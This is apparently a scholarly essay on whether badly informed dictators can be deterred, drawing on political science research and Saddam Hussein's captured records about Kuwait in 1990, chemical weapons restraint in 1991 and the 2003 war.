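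A leader's fear of his own officials could also confound the comparison, because it makes him more likely to fragment his government and might independently make him more willing to gamble abroad to strengthen his position at home. Jost's case studies help here because they show what officials knew and whether the leader heard it. But Mastro objects that Jost treats that information as clearer than it was. Officials often disagree and lack important facts, and a leader may reject an accurate report because it conflicts with what he already believes.

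### Nuclear weapons programmes

Starting a nuclear weapons programme is a more serious decision than entering most military disputes, because it can bring sanctions or an attack. Earlier studies found that regime type made little or no difference to whether a state pursued nuclear weapons. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argued that those studies wrongly treated all dictatorships alike. They separated personalist regimes from the rest and found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

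Like Narang and Sagan, Way and Weeks stress that few people can restrain personalist rulers. These rulers also have a motive to seek the bomb, because they see it as a way to protect their regimes. Weeks told On Wisconsin that they do not feel the international consequences the way others do. A ruler who expects other people to bear most of the hardship can accept sanctions even when he fully understands what they will do to his country.

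This finding suggests that sanctions and diplomatic isolation are weak threats against such rulers. But it also suggests that these rulers worry about foreign attack and plan years ahead to prevent it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot recognise danger.

The effects of bad information may be clearer in how nuclear programmes turn out. Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) examines Iraq and Libya, which both pursued the bomb for years without building one. A ruler who cannot find out whether his scientists are making progress is badly informed about his own government, but he may still understand a threat to bomb his laboratories.

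### Democracies miscalculate too

Democratic leaders misjudge wars as well, sometimes for the same reasons as dictators.

Lyndon Johnson inherited a fairly effective system for making foreign policy and deliberately weakened it. He cared most about civil rights and his domestic programme, the Great Society, and he feared that officials would leak information to damage him, so he moved the important discussions from the National Security Council to a small Tuesday lunch. Several officials who doubted that escalation in Vietnam would work, including George Ball at the State Department, had little influence. War games had also forecast that bombing would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

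Much of the accurate information in Johnson's government did not reach him or was not properly considered. Nobody risked prison or execution by disagreeing with him, but fear for his political programme was enough to produce some of the problems scholars associate with dictators. India's Jawaharlal Nehru had similar worries about his defence establishment. He set up military posts in territory disputed with China, believing that the Chinese were unlikely to retaliate, although his defence advisers feared that India could not hold them. China attacked and defeated India in 1962.

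The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 involved at least two separate errors, the first of which concerned weapons. In an official estimate in October 2002, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and in 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

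Robert Jervis later argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the agencies' conclusions were plausible given Iraq's past behaviour, but that the agencies were too confident in them. If he is right, much of this was an intelligence failure, and honest advice alone would not have prevented it because most of the advisers were wrong.

The second error was about what would happen after Saddam fell. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the views of American intelligence agencies, warned that rival groups might fight one another. The next month the army's chief of staff told Congress that the occupation could require several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the figure. The administration's error was much closer to disbelief than ignorance, because a free press and a large professional bureaucracy had made the warnings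 available but could not make it act on them.

Advice can be slanted even when advisers speak freely. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2024), Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub analysed 2,685 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish, or inclined to favour force, each of 1,134 decision-makers was. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own views.

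This is good evidence that advisers matter to leaders who make the final decision themselves, but all of it comes from one democracy. A dictator's advisers might have less influence because he ignores them, or more because he has no other source of information. Also, the study measures how advice changes policy, and a change towards confrontation is not necessarily a mistake.

Democracies may still misjudge wars less often. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won 93% of the wars they started between 1816 and 1987, compared with 60% for dictatorships. They attribute this partly to better information and partly to elected leaders choosing wars more carefully because voters punish defeat. The democratic figure rests on only about fifteen wars, and critics such as Michael Desch have disputed the choice of cases. Even if the figures are right, they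 don't show how much of the gap comes from information and how much from accountability, which is also unclear in Weeks's results.

### The missing successes

When deterrence works, a ruler usually decides that an attack is too dangerous and tells nobody. A dataset of crises therefore leaves out many threats that worked and includes far more of those that failed.

In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a debate about this problem. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended rational deterrence theory, which assumes that leaders weigh costs against benefits. They argued that its critics relied on case studies of crises, where deterrence had already failed or was close to failing. Such cases cannot show how often deterrence fails. Achen and Snidal also pointed out that the theory is meant to predict what leaders do, so evidence of muddled thinking does not refute it if leaders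 still behave roughly as it predicts.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein replied that failures are where researchers can examine the theory's explanation. If a challenger attacked despite a clear and credible threat, something other than a weak threat must have been responsible. In their case studies, leaders often attacked because they faced urgent political or strategic problems, and those pressures sometimes led them to underestimate the threat. Lebow and Stein also doubted that anyone could reliably count successes, because a historian would have to show that the other side intended to attack and that the threat changed its mind.

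Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 illustrates how pressure can make deterrence fail even when a leader understands the balance of power reasonably well. Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was militarily stronger, but he could not tolerate its continued occupation of Sinai, so he planned a limited war that did not depend on defeating Israel outright.

Achen and Snidal are right about frequency, and Lebow and Stein are right that failures can reveal causes. Suppose that personalist rulers and other leaders each have 1,000 occasions on which an attack is tempting:

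| | Personalist rulers | Other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting occasions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leader holds back because of a threat | 980 | 990 |
| Leader attacks | 20 | 10 |
| Attacks that rest on a misjudgment | 12 | 6 |

Counting attacks would show that personalist rulers attacked twice as often as the others, and studying only the attacks would show misjudgment in 60% of them for both groups. Neither method would show that threats had worked 98% of the time against personalist rulers and 99% of the time against the others. But if the personalist rulers had been tempted to attack on only 40 occasions, the same 20 attacks would mean that deterrence had failed half the time. The failure rate therefore depends on how often rulers were tempted to attack, which nobody knows.

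Not every peaceful year is a success for deterrence, either, because most governments don't want to attack most other countries. Crisis data also leave out rulers who overestimate risk. A ruler whose incompetent advisers exaggerate a foreign threat may give up an attack that would have succeeded.

### Small disputes and mortal dangers

Most militarised disputes pose little danger to the leaders who start them. The standard data include border incidents, shows of force and seizures of fishing boats, and most disputes kill nobody. Weeks's finding that personalist rulers start more disputes is therefore mainly evidence about acts with limited consequences.

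The margin for error is much narrower for such acts. In the earlier example, the true chance of punishment is 0.56 and the gain is 10. If the loss were 20 instead of 100, the expected loss would be 11.2, barely enough to deter. A ruler who put the chance of punishment at 0.45 would expect to lose only 9, so he would go ahead. The same error would not change his decision if the loss were 100. Modest misjudgments could therefore lead rulers into many extra disputes, even if they would almost never risk an act likely to get them overthrown.

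The crises Jost studies are generally more serious than the average dispute, and a few, like the one in 1969, carried some risk of nuclear war. But a state that fails in such a crisis typically just doesn't get what it wanted, and its leader often stays in power. Mao ruled until his death in 1976, and Deng remained China's dominant leader for more than a decade after the invasion of Vietnam.

Catastrophic acts are too rare for a similar statistical comparison. No leader has started a nuclear war against an opponent able to retaliate in kind, so there are no such failures of deterrence to compare across regimes. Rulers may have seen the danger clearly, or they may have had few strong reasons to risk it. We can't tell from statistics alone, without evidence of what individual rulers knew and feared.

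## Saddam Hussein's records: Kuwait and the chemical weapons he did not use

Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings with ministers, generals and foreign visitors. American forces seized the tapes, along with minutes, letters and intelligence reports, when they invaded Iraq in 2003. Scholars have used these records to study two decisions that seem to support opposite conclusions about whether he could be deterred. In August 1990 he invaded Kuwait, although he expected the United States to respond. A few months later he lost a war to an American-led coalition without using his chemical weapons.

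### The captured records

The captured records came to between 100 million and 200 million pages and nearly 2,000 hours of recorded meetings, according to Brill in *Reintroducing the Saddam Hussein Regime Collection of the Conflict Records Research Center*. By comparison, historians have recordings of eleven minutes of Hitler's private conversation and none of Stalin's.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does studies for the Pentagon, were among the first to use the records. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts from 87 of the tapes. From 2010 to 2015, outside scholars could also visit the Conflict Records Research Center in Washington, which held copies of roughly 0.1% of the pages and 10% of the recordings. The center then closed for lack of money.

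Access to the records is better now, but still awkward. The journalist Steve Coll sued the Pentagon for some of them while writing *The Achilles Trap* (2024), a book about Saddam and the CIA, and later gave them to a research institute in Washington. By late 2024, when the Wilson Center's *The Reopening of the Conflict Records Research Center Collections* appeared, 100 of them were free to read online. The Hoover Institution at Stanford University opened a fuller set that October, but researchers must read it on site and may not copy anything. Most of the captured files are still in a Pentagon database, and the originals went back to Iraq, where their fate is uncertain.

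The collection also has large gaps. Soldiers found some records in their proper place, some in rooms of material awaiting destruction and some in bags buried in a garden. Many tapes begin or end in the middle of a conversation. Translators worked in a hurry and often knew little about the subject, so names and dates are sometimes wrong. The gaps are probably largest in the records on weapons. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, notes that Saddam ordered his staff not to document his secret projects and appointed a committee to erase the records of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities.

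Even a complete tape contains only what people were willing to say in front of Saddam. Woods and colleagues think his advisers would have been surprised if he had not been recording them, though they faced greater dangers than being recorded. They sometimes misled him because he might punish whoever brought bad news, or because they wanted to hide something from a rival. Saddam also had an audience in mind. He wanted a place among the great figures of Arab history and may have kept the tapes partly to secure it.

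Saddam knew that people kept things from him. On a tape from July 1984, he worries that his subordinates are afraid to pass bad news up the chain of command. In the spring of 1991, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that his inner circle had been too scared to mention how low the soldiers' morale was. To that extent he resembled the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model, who knows he is badly informed, but he still had to guess what his officials were hiding.

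Saddam's remarks before an event are better evidence than his explanations afterwards, and his orders to generals are better evidence than his boasts to foreign guests. The most convincing statements are those he backed by taking risks or making sacrifices.

### Why waiting looked fatal

Iraq came out of its eight-year war with Iran owing its neighbours at least $80 billion, and by 1989 debt payments took up 22% of the government's budget. Low oil prices made the debt harder to pay, and Saddam blamed Kuwait for them. In July 1990 he demanded $2.4 billion for a disputed oil field and $12 billion for the damage Kuwait had done to the oil price (Avey, 2019, *Iraq versus the United States*). He also wanted Kuwait to cancel a $10 billion debt and lease him an island, but Kuwait rejected his demands.

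Saddam believed that the United States was behind Kuwait's behaviour. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, traces this belief to the end of the Cold War. As Soviet power shrank, Saddam predicted that the United States would have no equal for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance. He feared that the Americans and Israelis would use those years to destabilise his regime. By the summer of 1990, he and his colleagues had decided that Kuwait was pumping too much oil as part of that plan.

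In March 1990 Saddam told the deputy director of Iraq's military intelligence directorate that America was conspiring with Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to weaken Iraq's armed forces by lowering the price of oil. Two months later the same directorate reported that America and Britain were preparing the political ground for a strike on Iraq. The directorate may have had its own evidence, but it may also have been repeating Saddam's opinion back to him, as officials do in Jost's account of governments where people are afraid to speak.

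At least one person close to Saddam, his half-brother Sabawi, was less alarmed. In September 1989 another half-brother, Barzan, wrote in a letter that the Americans wanted to control the region and that only Iraq stood in their way. Sabawi, who had recently become head of intelligence, agreed that the United States and Israel were Iraq's main potential adversaries but found the letter too pessimistic. He doubted that Iraqi power threatened the vital interests of either country.

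The fear nevertheless seems to have been genuine. April Glaspie, the American ambassador, had heard the accusation from Iraqi officials and newspapers almost daily and concluded that Saddam really believed it. Avey finds that the Revolutionary Command Council, officially the regime's highest body, had real debates on some questions, but most of its members agreed about the American danger. They were wrong to conclude that Washington was directing a plot to bring them down, but they based that conclusion partly on facts. Iraq's economy was in trouble, Kuwait was being obstinate, and the United States was gradually building up its military ties in the Gulf.

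After the invasion, Taha Ramadan, a senior member of the council, asked his colleagues how they would have kept the people's loyalty if they had waited two more years and could not provide a minimal standard of living. Saddam compared Iraq to an army that has halted in front of a minefield and will die under artillery fire unless it crosses quickly. Ramadan was defending a decision the regime had already carried out, so his words alone would prove little. But Saddam had described the same danger in March, before there was an invasion to justify.

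### What Saddam expected from the Americans

Many commentators thought at the time that Saddam invaded because he believed the Americans would let him. On 25 July 1990, eight days before the invasion, he met April Glaspie, the American ambassador, in Baghdad. In the transcript that Iraq gave to Western journalists, she told him that her government had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as the one over Kuwait's border. *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War* recounts that writers in the New York Times and the New Republic concluded he had taken this as permission to invade.

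According to the American record of the meeting, Glaspie was referring to the exact position of the border, not to control of the country. She also told Saddam that the United States could never excuse settling a dispute by anything other than peaceful means. Three days later Washington instructed her to give him a similar message from President George H. W. Bush. Nobody has found a record of Saddam or his colleagues discussing the meeting before the invasion. That would be strange if the meeting had been decisive, although they could have discussed it without any tape surviving.

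The evidence that Saddam expected the Americans to act is stronger. On the day he met Glaspie, Iraqi military intelligence reported that the United States had declared it would intervene if Kuwait faced a serious threat. Saddam told Glaspie that the Americans could send planes and rockets and "hurt Iraq deeply". Tariq Aziz, his foreign minister, said in 1996 that it was "nonsense to think that the Americans would not attack us".

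Aziz was recalling events six years later and had a reason to make the regime seem realistic. The intelligence report and the remark to Glaspie are stronger evidence because both came before the invasion. But the report's existence does not prove that Saddam read it, and he may have mentioned American planes mainly to show that they did not frighten him. Avey also makes a simpler argument that is hard to rebut. Saddam believed the United States was using Kuwait against him, so he had little reason to think it would abandon Kuwait when he attacked.

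But Washington had never specifically told him that it would go to war over Kuwait, so he had to guess the size of its response from general statements and past behaviour.

### What he got wrong

Saddam expected the Americans to attack him but not to defeat him. In February 1990 he said the United States had left Lebanon as soon as some of its marines were killed, and he thought it would tire of a war in Kuwait just as quickly. During the fighting, an aide suggested Iraq would win if it inflicted 5,000 casualties on the Americans, and Saddam interrupted to say 500 would be enough.

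He also thought the Americans depended on air power, which he despised, because they feared casualties. Five days after the invasion he challenged his colleagues to name one time an aeroplane had settled anything. So he planned what Woods calls a "pufferfish" defence, in which Iraq would look big enough to make the enemy hesitate and then bargain. The plan depended on coalition soldiers coming within reach. After two weeks of bombing, Iraq had done them no serious harm, so Saddam's forces raided the Saudi town of Khafji to draw them into a ground battle. Iraq suffered heavy losses and gained almost nothing, yet its leaders considered the raid a major victory.

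Only about 150 Americans died in combat in the war, so nobody found out whether 500 deaths would have been enough. Saddam's view of American casualties had some basis, since Lebanon was a precedent and Americans argued before the war about how many lives victory would take. His greater mistake was to think that his army could inflict such losses. Its weapons were on average twelve years older than the Americans', and he had weakened it by returning to coup-proofing after the war with Iran.

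The people who might have corrected Saddam learned of the plan to invade Kuwait too late. General Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that the Republican Guard had staged the invasion without his knowledge. The historian Amatzia Baram said at a 2010 Washington Institute forum that Saddam told his leadership council only four hours before the troops crossed the border.

Saddam had a sound military reason for secrecy. In 1961 an earlier Iraqi leader had pressed his claim to Kuwait so openly that Britain had time to send troops. But Saddam hid his plan from his own professional soldiers as well as from the Americans. Woods told the same forum that Saddam insisted on raw information from his intelligence services and did the analysis himself. That rule cannot have been absolute, since military intelligence gave him judgments as well as facts, but it meant that he often relied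 on his own analysis of American politics, despite having little experience of the outside world.

### Cornered, misinformed or both

The four questions have different answers for different parts of the decision. There was accurate information in Baghdad about how likely the United States was to respond, and Saddam probably received and believed it. Some of his officers may have known better than he did how well his army would fight, but he did not ask them. Most of his colleagues shared his mistake about the supposed plot, so silence among frightened advisers can explain only part of it.

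The hardest question is whether he would have acted differently with better information, and the earlier deterrence condition can show why it is hard. Iraq invaded openly, so the chance of identification is 1. Suppose that the chance of retaliation is 0.8, that Saddam would lose 100 in a war and that Kuwait is worth 10 to him. Suppose also that he wrongly believes that he will lose 50 to the plot unless he takes Kuwait, and that he would lose only 60 in a war because the Americans would soon give up.

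| What Saddam believes | Expected loss from war | Value of invading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about both | 80 | 10 | Refrains |
| There is a plot, but a war would cost 100 | 80 | 60 | Refrains |
| There is no plot, but a war would cost only 60 | 48 | 10 | Refrains |
| There is a plot, and a war would cost only 60 | 48 | 60 | Invades |

With these numbers, correcting either mistake would have kept Saddam out of Kuwait. But if he had expected to lose 80 from the plot, the value of invading would have been 90, and he would have invaded even with an accurate view of the war. Baram's account is closer to the example in the table, because he argues that Saddam's confidence that he could fight the Americans to a standstill contributed directly to the invasion. Avey puts more weight on the fear of collapse. If Avey is right, it would have been harder to stop Saddam with information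 about American strength alone.

Saddam was therefore partly a cornered gambler, but he felt cornered because of a false belief about American intentions. More threats would not have corrected that belief and might have strengthened it.

It is also not unusual for a weaker state to take on a stronger one. *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein* (Schneider, 2009) cites a RAND study in which weaker powers started wars with stronger ones in 17 of 76 conflicts between 1816 and 1974. Some of their leaders misjudged the odds, while others expected their position only to get worse or valued a cause more than their own survival.

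The months after the invasion offer a partial test, because the danger became much clearer. The United States assembled a coalition and sent a large army to Saudi Arabia, but Saddam stayed in Kuwait. In October he told the Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov that a withdrawal would not end the American siege. On 14 January 1991, a day before the United Nations deadline, he described the assurance dilemma to Yemeni officials, telling them that he had no guarantees if he left.

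Saddam changed his mind about leaving Kuwait only under bombing. On 15 February Iraq offered to withdraw, but on conditions that the Americans would not accept. A week later Aziz agreed in Moscow to an immediate and unconditional withdrawal, and on 23 February Saddam told his colleagues that it was better to pull the troops out themselves than to let the enemy do it. By then Bush was also demanding that Iraq complete its withdrawal within 48 hours, which would have forced it to abandon about half its tanks and artillery in Kuwait. Saddam needed those weapons to keep control of Iraq, so he rejected the ultimatum, and the coalition began its ground attack on 24 February.

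So Saddam could respond to danger once he saw that he might lose the army his rule depended on. But he saw this only after five weeks of air strikes, which was too late for deterrence, since a deterrent has to work before the bombing starts.

### The warning about chemical weapons

Iraq had often used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1991 it had large stocks of them. On 9 January the American secretary of state, James Baker, met Aziz in Geneva with a letter from Bush to Saddam. In it, Bush warned that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition.

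Baker went further in person, saying that if Iraq used such weapons, the American people would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it, and the United States would aim to remove the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. According to *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000), Baker did not speak openly of nuclear weapons but later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that America might use them. This part of the warning was a bluff, since Bush had decided in December not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons.

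The warning may not have reached Saddam. Buch and Sagan (2013) report in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* that Aziz refused to deliver Bush's letter, and that Saddam, after his own capture, told interrogators he had not known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. But the Iraqi minutes of the meeting agree closely with Baker's account, so somebody on the Iraqi side wrote the threat down correctly. Aziz may have softened it when he got home. Or Saddam may have known about it and not wanted to admit that an American threat had affected him.

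### Orders and evacuation drills

Within days of the Geneva meeting, Saddam told Hussein Kamil and his air force commander to make sure the chemical and biological warheads were ready. He named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the cities of Israel as targets. One of them asked when Iraq would use the weapons, and Saddam answered that it would do so only if there was "a great necessity".

On 8 January, the day before Baker spoke to Aziz, the commander of Iraq's missile force received instructions to use chemical and biological weapons if ordered to or if Iraq suffered a massive strike. Saddam told him personally that conventional warheads would come first. A trusted bodyguard ran a separate radio and telephone network so that Saddam could change this instruction with a code word. Saddam kept much looser control over the burning of Kuwait's oil wells, letting officers on the spot decide when to do it.

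The regime had also been thinking about American nuclear weapons for months. In October, Izzat al-Duri told the Revolutionary Command Council that the United States might destroy two or three cities if the war dragged on and began to divide the American people. In November, Aziz warned that using chemical weapons would give the Americans an excuse for a nuclear attack. Avey points out that this was about two months before Aziz met Baker.

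Iraq prepared seriously for a nuclear attack. A committee met from 17 to 20 October to plan the evacuation of Baghdad and studied what a 20-kiloton bomb, somewhat larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, would do to the city. On 21 December the government held a large evacuation drill in Saddam City, a poor district of the capital. The Republican Guard spread out its forces so that one bomb could not destroy too many of them.

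At a council meeting on 29 December, Ali Hassan al-Majid, a cousin of Saddam's, complained that the official explanations of nuclear bombs were terrifying people. Saddam agreed that the government should say less about the bomb and proposed instead that every city dweller make friends with somebody in the countryside. All this is hard to dismiss as a performance, because the regime was damaging its own people's morale.

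In some ways Saddam's government overrated the danger. The Republican Guard's commander planned for an attack by nuclear-armed Pershing missiles in Saudi Arabia, although the United States had already destroyed most of its Pershings and there is no evidence that it had any in the area. In October 1990 the Los Angeles Times quoted American military officials saying they had no plans to use nuclear weapons in response to a chemical attack. A better-informed ruler would have been less afraid of nuclear retaliation, so these errors probably made Saddam more cautious, like the false alarms in Egorov and Sonin's model.

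### Four explanations for restraint

Many American officials believed the threat of nuclear retaliation had stopped Saddam from using chemical weapons, and some Iraqis agreed. General Wafic al-Samarrai, the wartime head of military intelligence, said after the war that Saddam was convinced the Americans would respond to a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. In 1995 Aziz and other officials told United Nations inspectors much the same.

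Sagan gives three reasons to distrust this testimony. By 1995 Saddam could win sympathy abroad by presenting Iraq as the victim of a nuclear threat. At home, it sounded better to say he had spared the people a nuclear holocaust than to admit he had been afraid of losing power. Finally, Saddam did two of the three things Bush's letter had forbidden. He ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi forces set fire to the oil fields.

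The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because Saddam may have doubted that anyone would drop a nuclear bomb over burning oil wells but thought it quite possible after a chemical attack on Tel Aviv. Baker had also tied his spoken threats of vengeance and overthrow specifically to chemical and biological weapons. So although Saddam defied part of the letter by burning the oil fields, he may still have heeded its most serious warning.

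Palkki raised a better objection at the Washington Institute forum. Saddam thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons even if he did not use chemical ones, and the drills support this. A threat deters a ruler only to the extent that he thinks the forbidden act makes punishment more likely. If Saddam put the chance of a nuclear attack at 20% without using chemical weapons and 30% after using them, only the extra ten percentage points would deter him from using them. Nobody knows what numbers he had in mind, but Aziz's comment in November suggests that at least one senior adviser thought using chemical weapons would make a real difference to the risk.

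The threat to overthrow the regime has a similar problem. Palkki notes that Saddam had believed since the late 1970s that the United States wanted to topple him. Buch and Sagan add that Baker had earlier threatened regime change if Iraq simply refused to leave Kuwait. Yet Saddam also thought that the Americans' fear of casualties would keep them from overthrowing him. A chemical attack could have made them angry enough to accept those casualties and invade Baghdad, so the threat may have had more force than Palkki allows.

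Practical difficulties can explain only part of Iraq's restraint. Coalition troops found no sign that Iraq had moved chemical weapons into the Kuwaiti theatre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so its soldiers there may have had none to use. But Hussein Kamil told Saddam in January that the weapons were ready, and Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles, yet all 43 missiles it fired at Israeli cities carried conventional warheads.

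The remaining explanation is that Saddam was saving the weapons as a deterrent. Buch and Sagan argue that he meant them to prevent a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on Iraq and to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. He later told his interrogators that Iraq had not used them because its sovereignty had not been in danger, and that people would have called him stupid if he had used them. The recorded instruction from January and his exaggerated faith in the weapons both fit this explanation well. He told his advisers that the weapons were 200 times more powerful than those Iraq had used against Iran.

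Golov reaches a similar conclusion about the missile attacks on Israel. Saddam believed that he could hit Israeli cities with unconventional warheads and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. Golov therefore thinks American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role.

That goes too far if deterrence includes the fear of what an opponent could do, whether or not it has made a threat. Saddam's plan to hold his weapons in reserve made sense only if using them early would leave him worse off. Early use would have exhausted his best means of protecting Baghdad and, as Aziz said in November, risked a nuclear reply. Avey gives the American arsenal more weight for this reason, while agreeing that Iraqi leaders had set their own limits on using the weapons before Baker's warning.

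On this evidence, Baker's words probably did little more than reinforce Saddam's existing policy, though the weapons behind those words were one reason for that policy. Palkki took a middle position, saying that deterrence had worked, but for several reasons at once. It is impossible to be more exact because the weapons records were erased, and if Saddam ever told an adviser that Baker had changed his mind, nobody may have written it down.

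### Why he ran one risk and avoided the other

Saddam's advisers were no better in January, when he kept his chemical warheads in storage, than they had been in August, when he invaded Kuwait. The same fears and the same habit of deciding alone shaped both decisions, so bad advice alone cannot explain why he invaded but held back the chemical weapons.

One difference was that Saddam thought waiting in 1990 would destroy his regime, whereas he lost little by holding back chemical weapons in 1991, because he could still use them later. He also had less to gain in 1991. Chemical warheads on a few dozen missiles could have killed many people in Israel or Saudi Arabia, but they would probably not have stopped the army that was coming to expel him from Kuwait.

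The other difference was how much Saddam needed to know. To see that invading Kuwait was a mistake, he had to judge how many casualties Americans would accept, how much damage their aircraft could do and how well his own soldiers would fight, which were the subjects he was worst informed about. He could see without that knowledge that a nuclear bomb on Baghdad would be a disaster. In 1979 he imagined the Americans threatening to use one if an Arab army did not halt its advance on Israel, and he said that Iraq would halt. This is close to Waltz's argument that a rough idea of the damage is enough to deter a leader.

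But the restraint was less secure than it looks in hindsight. Saddam had told his commanders that if they could no longer hear his voice, someone else would give the order to attack. On 28 January an explosion in the war zone was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon. If the Iraqis in charge of the missiles had mistaken the explosion for a nuclear attack while out of touch with Saddam, they might have fired chemical warheads at Israel even though he still wanted to wait.

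Saddam's restraint also depended on what the Americans did. Bush ended the ground war after 100 hours and left the regime in place. Iraqi leaders concluded that their chemical and biological weapons had kept American forces out of Baghdad, while Baker believed that his own warning had prevented their use. Saddam never faced the emergency he had been saving them for. His behaviour in 1991 is therefore good evidence that he could be deterred while he still expected to survive, but much weaker evidence of what he would have done after losing that expectation.

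## Saddam Hussein's records: disarmament and the war of 2003

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove Saddam from power. He had once kept chemical weapons in reserve for such an emergency, but Iraq had secretly destroyed them soon after the Gulf War. Over the next twelve years he failed to convince Washington that they were gone. When the invasion came, he did not expect American troops to reach Baghdad. By then fear had made the information he received very unreliable, especially about his own army, but it is less clear that better information would have saved him.

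### How bad news was lost

The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a study that Kevin Woods led for the American military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis, draws on captured documents and dozens of interviews with senior Iraqis. The interviewees had reasons to blame their defeat on Saddam, but they gave similar accounts of what happened to anyone who brought him bad news.

At a low point in the war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice, and the minister of health suggested that he step down until the fighting was over. According to one of the minister's relatives, Saddam had him taken away at once, and the minister's wife received his body in pieces the next day. An army brigadier later spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraq's.

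For a short time after the Gulf War, officers could still be fairly candid. In 1991 Iraq's defence ministry admitted that the coalition had overwhelmed its air defences and that Iraqi pilots were often afraid to fly, according to *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010). But Saddam considered the war a success because he had survived it, and his officers learned to agree. In 1994 he gave his commanders the memoirs of the American and British generals who had defeated them and told them to correct the errors in the books.

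General Raad Hamdani of the Republican Guard tried to revive the discussion at a military conference in December 1995. He told Saddam that Iraq was falling further behind the United States and should replace its heavy armoured units with light infantry who could fight as guerrillas. Saddam angrily accused him of thinking like an American. The speakers who had planned to make similar points changed their talks. Two days later the air force, which had been due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training, reported instead that it would grow stronger.

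Saddam's anger may have been partly for show, since he evidently knew more about Iraq's weakness than he let anyone say in front of him. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis notes that he was ordering studies of other countries' wars against the Americans, and in 2003 he kept his air force out of the fighting because he thought it would be worse than useless.

Officials also lied for profit. The Military Industrialization Commission, which developed Iraq's weapons, promised Saddam devices that its experts knew they could not build, and some of the experts faked designs to show progress. A speaker on the project's findings told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials received cars and money in return.

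Saddam relied on his family, but they could mislead him too. In 2000 he told his son Qusay to deal with about seventy broken-down military vehicles. Republican Guard mechanics took the repair money but only cleaned and painted the vehicles. When an inspector asked drivers to move them, none would start. Qusay ordered his staff not to tell Saddam, because he had already told his father that the vehicles worked.

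### What coup-proofing did to information

After the uprisings of 1991, Saddam's first priority for his armed forces was to protect the regime, followed by preparing for threats from neighbouring countries and then for another American attack. He had reason to worry about his own soldiers, since members of the Republican Guard had been involved in at least one coup attempt in the 1990s. He therefore restricted training and troop movements, and discouraged commanders from meeting even socially. The Republican Guard could not enter Baghdad, and the army could not have maps of the city.

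These measures stopped officers from comparing what they knew. Hamdani, who by 2003 commanded a Republican Guard corps, said he could not officially ask his own divisions about plans that headquarters had sent them directly. Before a staff meeting, he made sure that all the spies in his corps were present, including those he was not supposed to know about, because a spy who missed it might report a secret gathering.

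Saddam's choice of commander for the Special Republican Guard, the force responsible for the regime's final defence, is a clear example of the loyalty-competence trade-off. He chose his cousin Barzan Abd al-Ghafur. Another general explained that Barzan was not intelligent enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join anyone else's plot. Barzan spent most of the war in hiding.

Two Republican Guard divisions show how much a ruler's trust can affect what his officers find out. The commander of the Al-Nida Division came from Tikrit, Saddam's home region. He planned his own training and contacted other commanders during the war to learn what was happening. The commander of the Baghdad Division, who lacked this connection, needed approval from headquarters to move a brigade. Staff officers who had never visited his area chose positions for even his smallest units. The Al-Nida commander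 later said he had so much more freedom because he was a Tikriti and the others were not.

### The defence of Baghdad

On 18 December 2002 the Republican Guard's chief of staff showed his commanders a map of Baghdad with coloured rings drawn around the city. When the Americans reached the outer ring, the defenders would all withdraw to the next one on Saddam's order, and they would fight to the death at the last ring. The plan ignored the rivers around the city and did not explain how whole divisions could retreat at once under air attack.

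Hamdani and a few others objected to the plan. Qusay answered that Saddam had already signed it and that their job was to make it work. Most generals praised the plan. Sultan Hashim, the defence minister and a respected soldier with forty years of experience, said nothing. That same month some Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the truth about their forces. His secretary stopped them before the meeting and told them to make Saddam happy, so they lied again.

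Hamdani had suggested using the cities to offset American technology. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judges that this would probably have caused many more American casualties without changing the result. Better advice was available, but at most it would have made Iraq's defeat slower and bloodier.

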